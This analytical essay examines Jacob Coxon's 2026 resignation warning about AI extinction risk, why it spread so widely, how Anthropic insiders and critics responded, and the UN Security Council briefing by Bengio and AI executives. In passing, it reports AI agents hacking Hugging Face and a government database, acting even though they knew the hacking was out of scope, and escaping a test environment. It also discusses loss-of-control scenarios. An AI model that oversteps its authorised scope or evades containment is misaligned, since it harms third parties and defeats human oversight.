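Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. He therefore lost nothing he already owned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked shares he had earned. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, praised Coxon for giving up his Anthropic shares, but he gave up the chance to earn them.

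The warning cost him his salary and every share he would have earned by staying and keeping quiet. Waiting two months to post the same warning would have earned him only two more months' pay and the first instalment of shares. Nobody has published the value of that instalment, but someone who cared mainly about money would have waited. Someone who cared mainly about attention might not have, because AI was getting heavy news coverage in September.

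Sources disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would make his stay about ten weeks at most. The political scientist Ian Bremmer said six weeks. An earlier vesting date would make his sacrifice look more deliberate, because he would have been closer to receiving the money. A shorter stay mostly affects his expertise, since he would have seen less of how Anthropic works.

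Coxon told Axios, correctly, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still held shares in OpenAI, which was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan put at more than $1 trillion. If frightening talk makes AI look powerful, he could profit from those shares. He could also profit if his criticism sent Anthropic's customers to OpenAI, its chief rival.

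Neither motive fits what he wrote. He criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, and he suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. On balance, his OpenAI shares make his warning slightly more credible, because such a ban would greatly reduce their value.

His OpenAI shares make his warning only slightly more credible, because he could not have expected to affect their price much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shares were worth $1 million, that a ban would halve their value, and that he thought his posts raised the chance of a ban by one in a thousand. His expected loss would be $500. The shares probably mattered more as savings, since a researcher with shares from about three years at OpenAI can afford to leave a job. But if OpenAI could still stop former employees from selling their shares, he was criticising a company with some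 power over his money.

### How far the warning travelled

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Fortune's business editor compared Coxon's post with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. The article's counts were taken at different lengths of time after each post was published.

| Who resigned | Position | Views | When counted |
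|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | About 150 million | 10 September 2026, within two days |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of the superalignment team, OpenAI | 6.1 million | As reported on 10 September 2026, after more than two years |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of the Safeguards Research team, Anthropic | About 1 million | After 48 hours |

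Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's, which is the fairest comparison because both counts cover about two days. It had about 25 times as many as Leike's, even though Leike's had been up for two years. Coxon was the least senior of the three, so a warning can reach a large audience without a senior author.

These figures overstate how many people read the warning. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Many viewers also stopped at the first post. On 10 September, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) published a copy of the post claiming that AI could kill everyone. That copy showed 24.1 million views, about a sixth of the first post's total but still four times Leike's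 figure.

### Rival explanations for the reach

News of Coxon's lost shares cannot explain the first surge in views. His post already had more than 115 million views when Axios revealed on 9 September that he had left two months before his shares vested. It had about 150 million the next afternoon and 169 million on 13 September, by paddo's count. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) showed the same figure two days later. About two-thirds of the views came before the disclosure, and growth kept slowing after it, so the news does not seem to have set off a second surge.

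Coxon announced his resignation in his first sentence, and some readers may have assumed it was a sacrifice. Leike and Sharma had also announced resignations, so losing a job cannot explain why Coxon's audience was so much larger than theirs.

According to paddo, the post spread because colleagues confirmed it, whereas people inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, agreed. Both replied on the night of the resignation, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, so their replies came early enough to help the post spread.

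This explanation is plausible, but the post's popularity may also have prompted the confirmation. A senior researcher has little reason to answer a junior colleague's post that nobody is reading, and more reason once millions are asking whether it is true. Confirmation probably increased press coverage more than early views, because it let journalists report what Anthropic's own safety researchers believed instead of one man's opinion.

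Lichtenberg gives more weight to public anger about data centres, the huge buildings of computers that run AI. There was very little opposition to them in 2024. According to the polls he cites, opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. People already angry with the industry were presumably more willing to share an accusation against it.

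Anger alone cannot explain much of the gap with Sharma. Opposition rose from about a third of the public to about 70%, roughly doubling, while the number of views differed by a factor of 150. Someone who objects to a noisy building and a higher bill also has no particular reason to believe warnings of human extinction.

The summer's security incidents are a better match for the content of the warning. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. Forlini thought the attack gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue. Engagious' focus groups that August found an account of a real incident much more persuasive than warnings from chief executives. Leike and Sharma had no such example to point to. But in July, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 company employees signed a letter about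 the pace of AI development, and it caused far less excitement than Coxon did. So the incidents alone were not enough to cause that reaction, though they may have been necessary.

Lichtenberg treats the messages of Coxon, Leike and Sharma as much the same, but they differed considerably. Leike complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Sharma wrote a two-page, footnoted letter about "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and said he planned to study poetry and become "invisible". CNN called the letter cryptic and noted that it did not say why he was leaving. Coxon said that two named companies were gambling with everyone's lives. His message is easier to understand and more frightening, and its clarity might explain much of the difference in how people responded, regardless of who sent it.

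He also had help. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the post within a quarter of an hour, according to paddo. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. The preparation shows that Coxon wanted to be heard, so he may have expected some fame to offset what he lost. It does not suggest that he was lying, because people who believe what they say also call journalists.

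A post that has started to spread can keep spreading for reasons unrelated to its merits. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a belief more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. In a related process, the information cascade, people copy a choice because so many others have already made it.

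Suppose people at first think a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and each person's own impression of it is right 60% of the time. Each person can also see whether earlier people shared it. If the first two find it convincing and share it, a third who finds it unconvincing should still lean towards believing it, because two favourable impressions outweigh one unfavourable one. Everyone who comes later is in the same position and will share it whatever they privately think. The first two shares justify raising the probability that the warning is true from 50% to about 69%. People had reposted Coxon 164,000 times by 13 September, but in this example the reposts after the first two add no further evidence.

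Real users repost things for many reasons, including mockery, so the example is only a rough guide. But it shows how a small early advantage could produce an enormous difference in reach, and why the size of Coxon's audience is poor evidence that he is right. Most likely, the incidents and a blunt message made people ready to listen, the early publicity and colleagues' replies helped the post start spreading, and reposts then led to more reposts. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each contributed.

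### Politicians and Anthropic

Politicians responded within about two days. US Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development.

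Sanders had already been working on that bill, so Coxon gave him an opportunity to present it more than a reason to write it. Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. That argument depends on Coxon and others who agreed with him being insiders, not on what Coxon had given up. The sacrifice seems to have mattered more to journalists such as Forlini, who said it showed Coxon was "putting his money where his mouth is".

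In its official reply, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for slower development on 12 September, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him.

Amodei's agreement was unusual, given that Google had disputed Gebru's account of her departure, but he risked little by agreeing. He had been warning of catastrophe for years and could hardly have called the same warning foolish when an employee gave it. As paddo points out, the two men agreed on the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary and that no private company should decide to build superintelligence. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, and Anthropic would keep setting its own pace. His reply is therefore good evidence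 that Coxon described Anthropic's beliefs accurately, but it is little help in judging whether the company acts on them responsibly.

### Critics

Many critics objected that Coxon had produced no evidence. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and warned that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots, or at least an example of a leader ignoring a warning sign.

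This is a fair criticism of the accusation that the companies behave irresponsibly, because a document could support or refute it. Coxon may have had no such document, since he said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, and he may also owe both companies confidentiality. The criticism is weaker against his claim about what insiders believe, because colleagues could publicly confirm or deny it, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it within hours.

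Bremmer questioned Coxon's expertise, saying he was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job." The remark ignored Coxon's years at OpenAI, but it had some basis, because Coxon trained models for a living and was not a specialist in making them safe. The objection had about 20,000 views in the copy that Osterhout reproduced, roughly one for every 8,000 views of the post it answered.

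Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was sincere but rejected his conclusion. He thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he took seriously AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. Coxon and Hubinger fear that AI will soon do the research that produces better AI, and that progress will then run out of control. Lambert expects such self-improvement to be "lossy", because current models are superhuman at some mathematics and programming but poor at intuition and creativity, and because people would still have to decide how to allocate a company's computers and staff. He therefore expects AI to speed up research by much less than insiders do.

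He also said that sincere insiders might be wrong because many of them bet on this technology early and were right again and again, which can make people too confident in their next forecast. He described staff at OpenAI and especially Anthropic as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. An honest person can still be biased, which is the distinction Wallace, Wegener and Petty tested. What Coxon gave up doesn't show that he was free of this bias, because a person under the influence of such a group would make the same sacrifice.

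Lambert also has something at stake. He supports open models, and wrote that he felt exposed because one deliberate attack with such a model could bring severe restrictions. A reader commented on his article that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a substantial loss of control without any self-improvement. According to the investigation the reader quoted, the agents knew the hacking was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks current systems are under control, but it does little to show that a later system would kill everyone, which is the claim Lambert rejected.

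### Warnings from people who stayed

In his reply, Hubinger went beyond Coxon's posts and put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

The admission about the plan is the more informative part. Hubinger's job gives him direct knowledge of what plans exist. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company and was about to offer shares to the public, so he risked annoying his employer, though perhaps not very much, since Amodei publicly agreed with Coxon five days later. Even so, it is hard to see what a safety researcher gains from telling customers and investors that the central problem remains unsolved.

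Hubinger's figure of 10% is a personal estimate. His access to unreleased models does not settle the question, and it does not seem to have made his estimate very different from those of other researchers. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical machine learning researcher also gave a 10% chance that losing control of AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's estimate implies a higher risk than the survey's, however, because it covers only ten years.

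Marks stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If that is true, it may be because senior people know more. It may also be that the people who founded or first joined a company like Anthropic did so because they were already worried, and now hold senior positions.

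Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had already left Anthropic, although several reports counted him as a third current employee who agreed. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), published on 11 September, he explained that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR, the independent testing organisation. Lichtenberg described him as an Anthropic safety researcher, and paddo listed him among people still at the company. The mistake matters because Benton no longer had an Anthropic salary to lose by agreeing, and it raised the reported number of named current employees confirming the account from two to three.

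Benton wrote that Hubinger, his former manager, meant what he said about the 10%, and that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before there was money in language models. As a friendly colleague, Benton is not an impartial witness, but Hubinger's earlier work is easy to check.

Two or three people who answer a post are a poor sample of a company, because those who agree have more reason to reply. The July letter is a much better guide to how common the concern is. It listed 1,171 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and Nolan later put the total at more than 1,300. In 2024, all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. An ordinary employee who signs beside a founder risks little, so each signature in July was weaker evidence of courage than a signature in 2024.

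But the letter asked only for tools to make a slowdown possible, so signing it did not mean sharing Coxon's fears. Lambert, who knows many people at these companies, thought a substantial group shared Coxon's views but was not sure it was a majority.

### Leaving or staying

Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. He did not tell them to resign, but Bengio's open letter a month later urged those who put safety first to leave. Others had already left without a campaign urging them to. Digital Market Reports reported in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

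Benton described how his former colleagues see the case for staying. They feel trapped in a race and believe that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, though they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. People who stay can also use the newest models, argue with those who decide when to release them, and do safety research that is impossible elsewhere.

The argument about replacement is weaker than it sounds. A worried researcher whom the company can easily replace with someone who does the same work was not changing much, while the resignation of one who is hard to replace slows the company down. Staying does more good than leaving only if conscientious people use their position to change decisions in ways their successors would not. Some evidence suggests they can. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated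 the summer's incidents, partly in response to growing concern, which included the employees' letter. But the incidents alone might have forced the pauses, and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

How easily a researcher can reconcile staying at an AI company with fearing AI also depends on the job. Hubinger can say without contradiction that AI might kill everyone and that he spends his days trying to prevent it. Coxon's work made the models more powerful, so staying was much harder to reconcile with his fears. Critics of the companies reply that safety research also helps the companies release the next model. If so, the difference between the two kinds of work is less clear.

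A critic who leaves a company gains independence, but their knowledge of its unreleased systems goes out of date. Benton can describe what Anthropic had in August 2026, but not what it has trained since. He worried that the public lacked this knowledge too, and wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing, and that politicians would not restrain what they could not see. He chose to work for METR, an outside organisation that examines the companies, and called for stricter reporting of incidents and independent assessments. METR would have more work if governments agreed, so he has a modest stake in the proposal. A day later, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that Anthropic's employees have. Evaluators with such access can learn much of what insiders know while being paid by someone else, although they still need the company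 to let them in.

Resignations also change what outsiders hear from those who remain. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and 100 of them leave. The share of worried employees falls from 30% to 22% without anyone changing their mind. A later staff survey would look more reassuring, and the worried employees who stayed would have fewer allies when they objected to a release.

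Coxon's case suggests that people who leave and people who stay can make each other more credible. More than 1,100 employees had signed their names in July without causing much public alarm, and the world paid attention only after Coxon resigned. But Coxon could not prove what senior people at Anthropic believed, whereas Hubinger could because he was one of them and still worked there.

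## The UN Security Council session of September 2026: one message from a professor and two chief executives

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon resigned, the professor Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave much the same warning to the United Nations Security Council. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download, also briefed the council. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

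France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI was the Council's business because it spreads expertise that could be used in cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

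Delegates had sources other than the speakers for the facts of that summer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face, in its own timeline, counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. A UN scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio had just described the attack. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

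### Danger, remedy and the speakers' own positions

In his October letter, Bengio wrote that Altman and Amodei had "delivered speeches very similar to mine". He published his own in full as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. News reports quote only parts of Altman's and Amodei's speeches, so the table below may omit proposals they made. It draws on Bengio's text and three reports: Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

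| Speaker | Danger | Remedy | On his own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Misuse, loss of control, concentrated power | Licences, liability insurance, proof of safety to independent experts, incident reporting | Is working on AI that stays under human control |
| Altman | Misuse, loss of control, concentrated power | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, secure channels for sharing threats | OpenAI has slowed down on its own before and will again |
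| Amodei | Misuse, loss of control, concentrated power | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, verification, common tests, notice of serious incidents | Anthropic has the industry's best record of preventing these risks |
| Delangue | Unequal access to powerful AI | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did, more open-source AI | An AI agent attacked his company |

Bengio was right about the danger, but he and the executives differed more on remedies. He wanted developers to prove to outsiders that a system was safe before they trained or released it, and wanted licences like those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The executives mainly asked for shared ways to measure and report risks. Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe, but Xinhua's report mentions no outside body to judge that evidence.

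Both executives had asked for more elsewhere. Altman had proposed licences to the U.S. Senate in 2023, and in June Amodei had proposed letting the American government block unsafe models. They may have thought it pointless to ask as much of the Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

Amodei followed his warning that AI could be a risk to humanity with praise for Anthropic's safety record. Under the approach in *Williamson*, the praise is no more credible for appearing beside the warning. Altman and Amodei also promised to slow down when safety required it. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls for a slower pace.

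Bengio also had some stake in what he requested. He asked for international agreements to guarantee AI that is "safe by design", a phrase he also uses for the AI that his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build. He told the Council he was working towards controllable AI but did not name LawZero. A delegate who knew him only as co-chair of a UN panel could have missed that such agreements might bring LawZero money.

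Delangue had more reason than most to be frightened, yet he warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery. This position suits his business, because strict licensing could restrict the open models Hugging Face hosts. His request for full records of agents' actions fits his experience as a victim and would help outsiders check every company's claims, including OpenAI's.

### The executives' warnings as an admission

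Bengio told the Council that the companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He said he understood why many people suspected a marketing stunt, but replied that many independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. He relied on those experts to show that the incidents were real, and cited the companies only to show that even the builders acknowledged the risk.

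American evidence law treats this second use separately from statements against interest. Under Rule 801(d)(2), litigants can use an opposing party's own statement against it, even if the statement did the party no harm at the time. The rule's basis is that people can hardly object when an opponent holds them to their own words, and it does not assume that such statements are likely to be true. An executive's warning can be used the same way in politics. Having warned of catastrophe, Amodei would find it hard to tell a parliament that rules against it are unnecessary, whatever his reasons for the warning.

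The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the technology leaders were telling the Council that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

The first part of Miliband's argument holds even if the executives' motives are in doubt. If they are sincere, some of the people who know these systems best are afraid of them. If they are exaggerating for profit, they are misleading the public about their own products, which is another reason not to let them supervise themselves. But if they are exaggerating, the danger may be small, so their admission alone cannot justify licences or a ban. It better supports letting outsiders inspect the companies, since an inspection could help show whether the warnings are exaggerated.

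Governments had heard this admission before. In July 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the Council's first meeting on AI that the few big companies leading the race could not be trusted to guarantee safety (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). Anthropic was then much smaller than the technology giants, so he was partly criticizing competitors. In June 2026, Altman urged the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, not to cede their responsibilities to AI companies, a warning that also applied to his own company (The Star, 2026, *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*).

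Bengio had said that the companies claimed they would slow down if they could, and that they could. Altman told the Council that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race that forced it to make rash decisions. He meant to reassure, but this was another admission, probably unintended, and it weakens the founders' usual excuse that competition leaves them little choice, because a company that can slow down is responsible for how fast it goes. In his October letter, Bengio quoted Altman's sentence "We have a choice in front of us" and argued that the chief executives were not acting like people who believed it.

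### Headlines

The press presented the session mainly as a warning from the industry. Of eleven English-language headlines from just before and after it, eight mentioned executives or "tech leaders" but not Bengio. These included previews such as The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, and trade coverage such as Swartz's *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (2026). Only Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) named Bengio.

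Xinhua's headline mentioned no speaker, and its article began with Bengio. The phrase "AI leaders" in the headline of Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) could include him, but the article opened with the three executives and quoted him further down. The first version of Borenstein and Peltz's article for the Associated Press didn't mention him, but it quoted a different professor, Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, on autonomous weapons.

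These eleven headlines are not a representative sample, and two of them belong to versions of the same Associated Press story. They are also weak evidence of whom journalists believed. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) opened by noting how rarely OpenAI and Anthropic meet with governments to discuss existential risk. Bengio, by contrast, had briefed the Council on AI only a year earlier. It is also more surprising for an executive to ask governments to control his own product than for a professor to repeat a warning. The updated Associated Press story, published as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), highlighted that surprise in its headline, which had the leaders asking the UN to control "the AI technology we created".

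### Governments' responses

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom in the 1940s and said the international community must regulate it. He also compared it with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is the kind of image Delangue objected to.

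China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology and warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony". He called for more open-source models, as Delangue had, but this was already China's approach and favours Chinese developers. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later.

None of the government statements in these reports cited the speakers' interests as a reason to believe or discount them. Miliband came closest, because his argument depended on the warning coming from the people who build AI, but he said they were right and did not suggest that they lost anything by speaking. Kratsios rejected the remedy without accusing Altman or Amodei of seeking an advantage, although David Sacks had accused Anthropic of this while he was the White House's AI adviser. The reports quote only a few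 sentences from each government, so a delegate may have raised the subject without journalists reporting it. By contrast, the companies' self-interest is a central theme of Bengio's text.

Most of these positions predated the speeches. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Miliband's predecessor, Yvette Cooper, called for global rules in July. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI the day before the session. Miliband used nearly the same phrase the next day. Donald Trump, also speaking the day before the session, said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Neither Miliband nor Kratsios was likely to depart from his leader's speech because of what Altman said.

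The Council's debate in September 2025 is a rough comparison, because no company executive was among the briefers. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists them as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and two scientists, Bengio and the computer science professor Yejin Choi. Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI then too. He gave professors and chief executives much the same answer, which suggests that neither a speaker's independence nor an executive's admission had much influence on American policy.

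All four speakers in 2026 wanted better sharing of information about incidents, and this request made the most progress. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China that same week. But the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that the two countries were discussing a way to notify each other, so the speeches did not start the talks. The two governments could accept a limited arrangement that served them both while disagreeing about global rules.

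Broader cooperation was still only a proposal two months later. On 24 November, Guterres told the Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, and he asked for common baselines and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham was still urging countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

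### Separating the speaker from everything else

Much besides the speaker varied during the session, so it was not a controlled experiment. Bengio spoke first and held a UN post. Altman runs the company behind ChatGPT and was probably better known to most delegates. Amodei and Delangue appeared by video, and Delangue's connection was poor. There were three executives and only one professor, and the speakers proposed different remedies. Delegates heard all four before responding, so nobody can tell what they would have said after hearing only one.

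Researchers should test whether an executive's admission persuades people who distrust companies. An experiment that attributes the same warning to a professor or an executive could include a third group, who would read the professor's warning with the executive's admission quoted in support. Researchers should ask participants separately whether the danger is real and whether outsiders should inspect the companies. If the reasoning about admissions is right, the quotation should raise support for inspection even among people who think the executive is exaggerating.

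The other question is whether governments' positions depend on who speaks. Researchers could code each country's statements at the 2025 and 2026 meetings without knowing the year, then measure how well its 2025 position predicts its 2026 position. Because the summer's incidents happened between the meetings, a shift towards regulation would not show that the executives caused it. If hardly any government changed its position despite the incidents and the executives' pleas, that would be strong evidence that existing policy mattered more than the speaker. Countries with no settled AI policy in 2025 would be the most informative. There may have been many, since only five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's main debate in 2022, compared with 128 in 2026.
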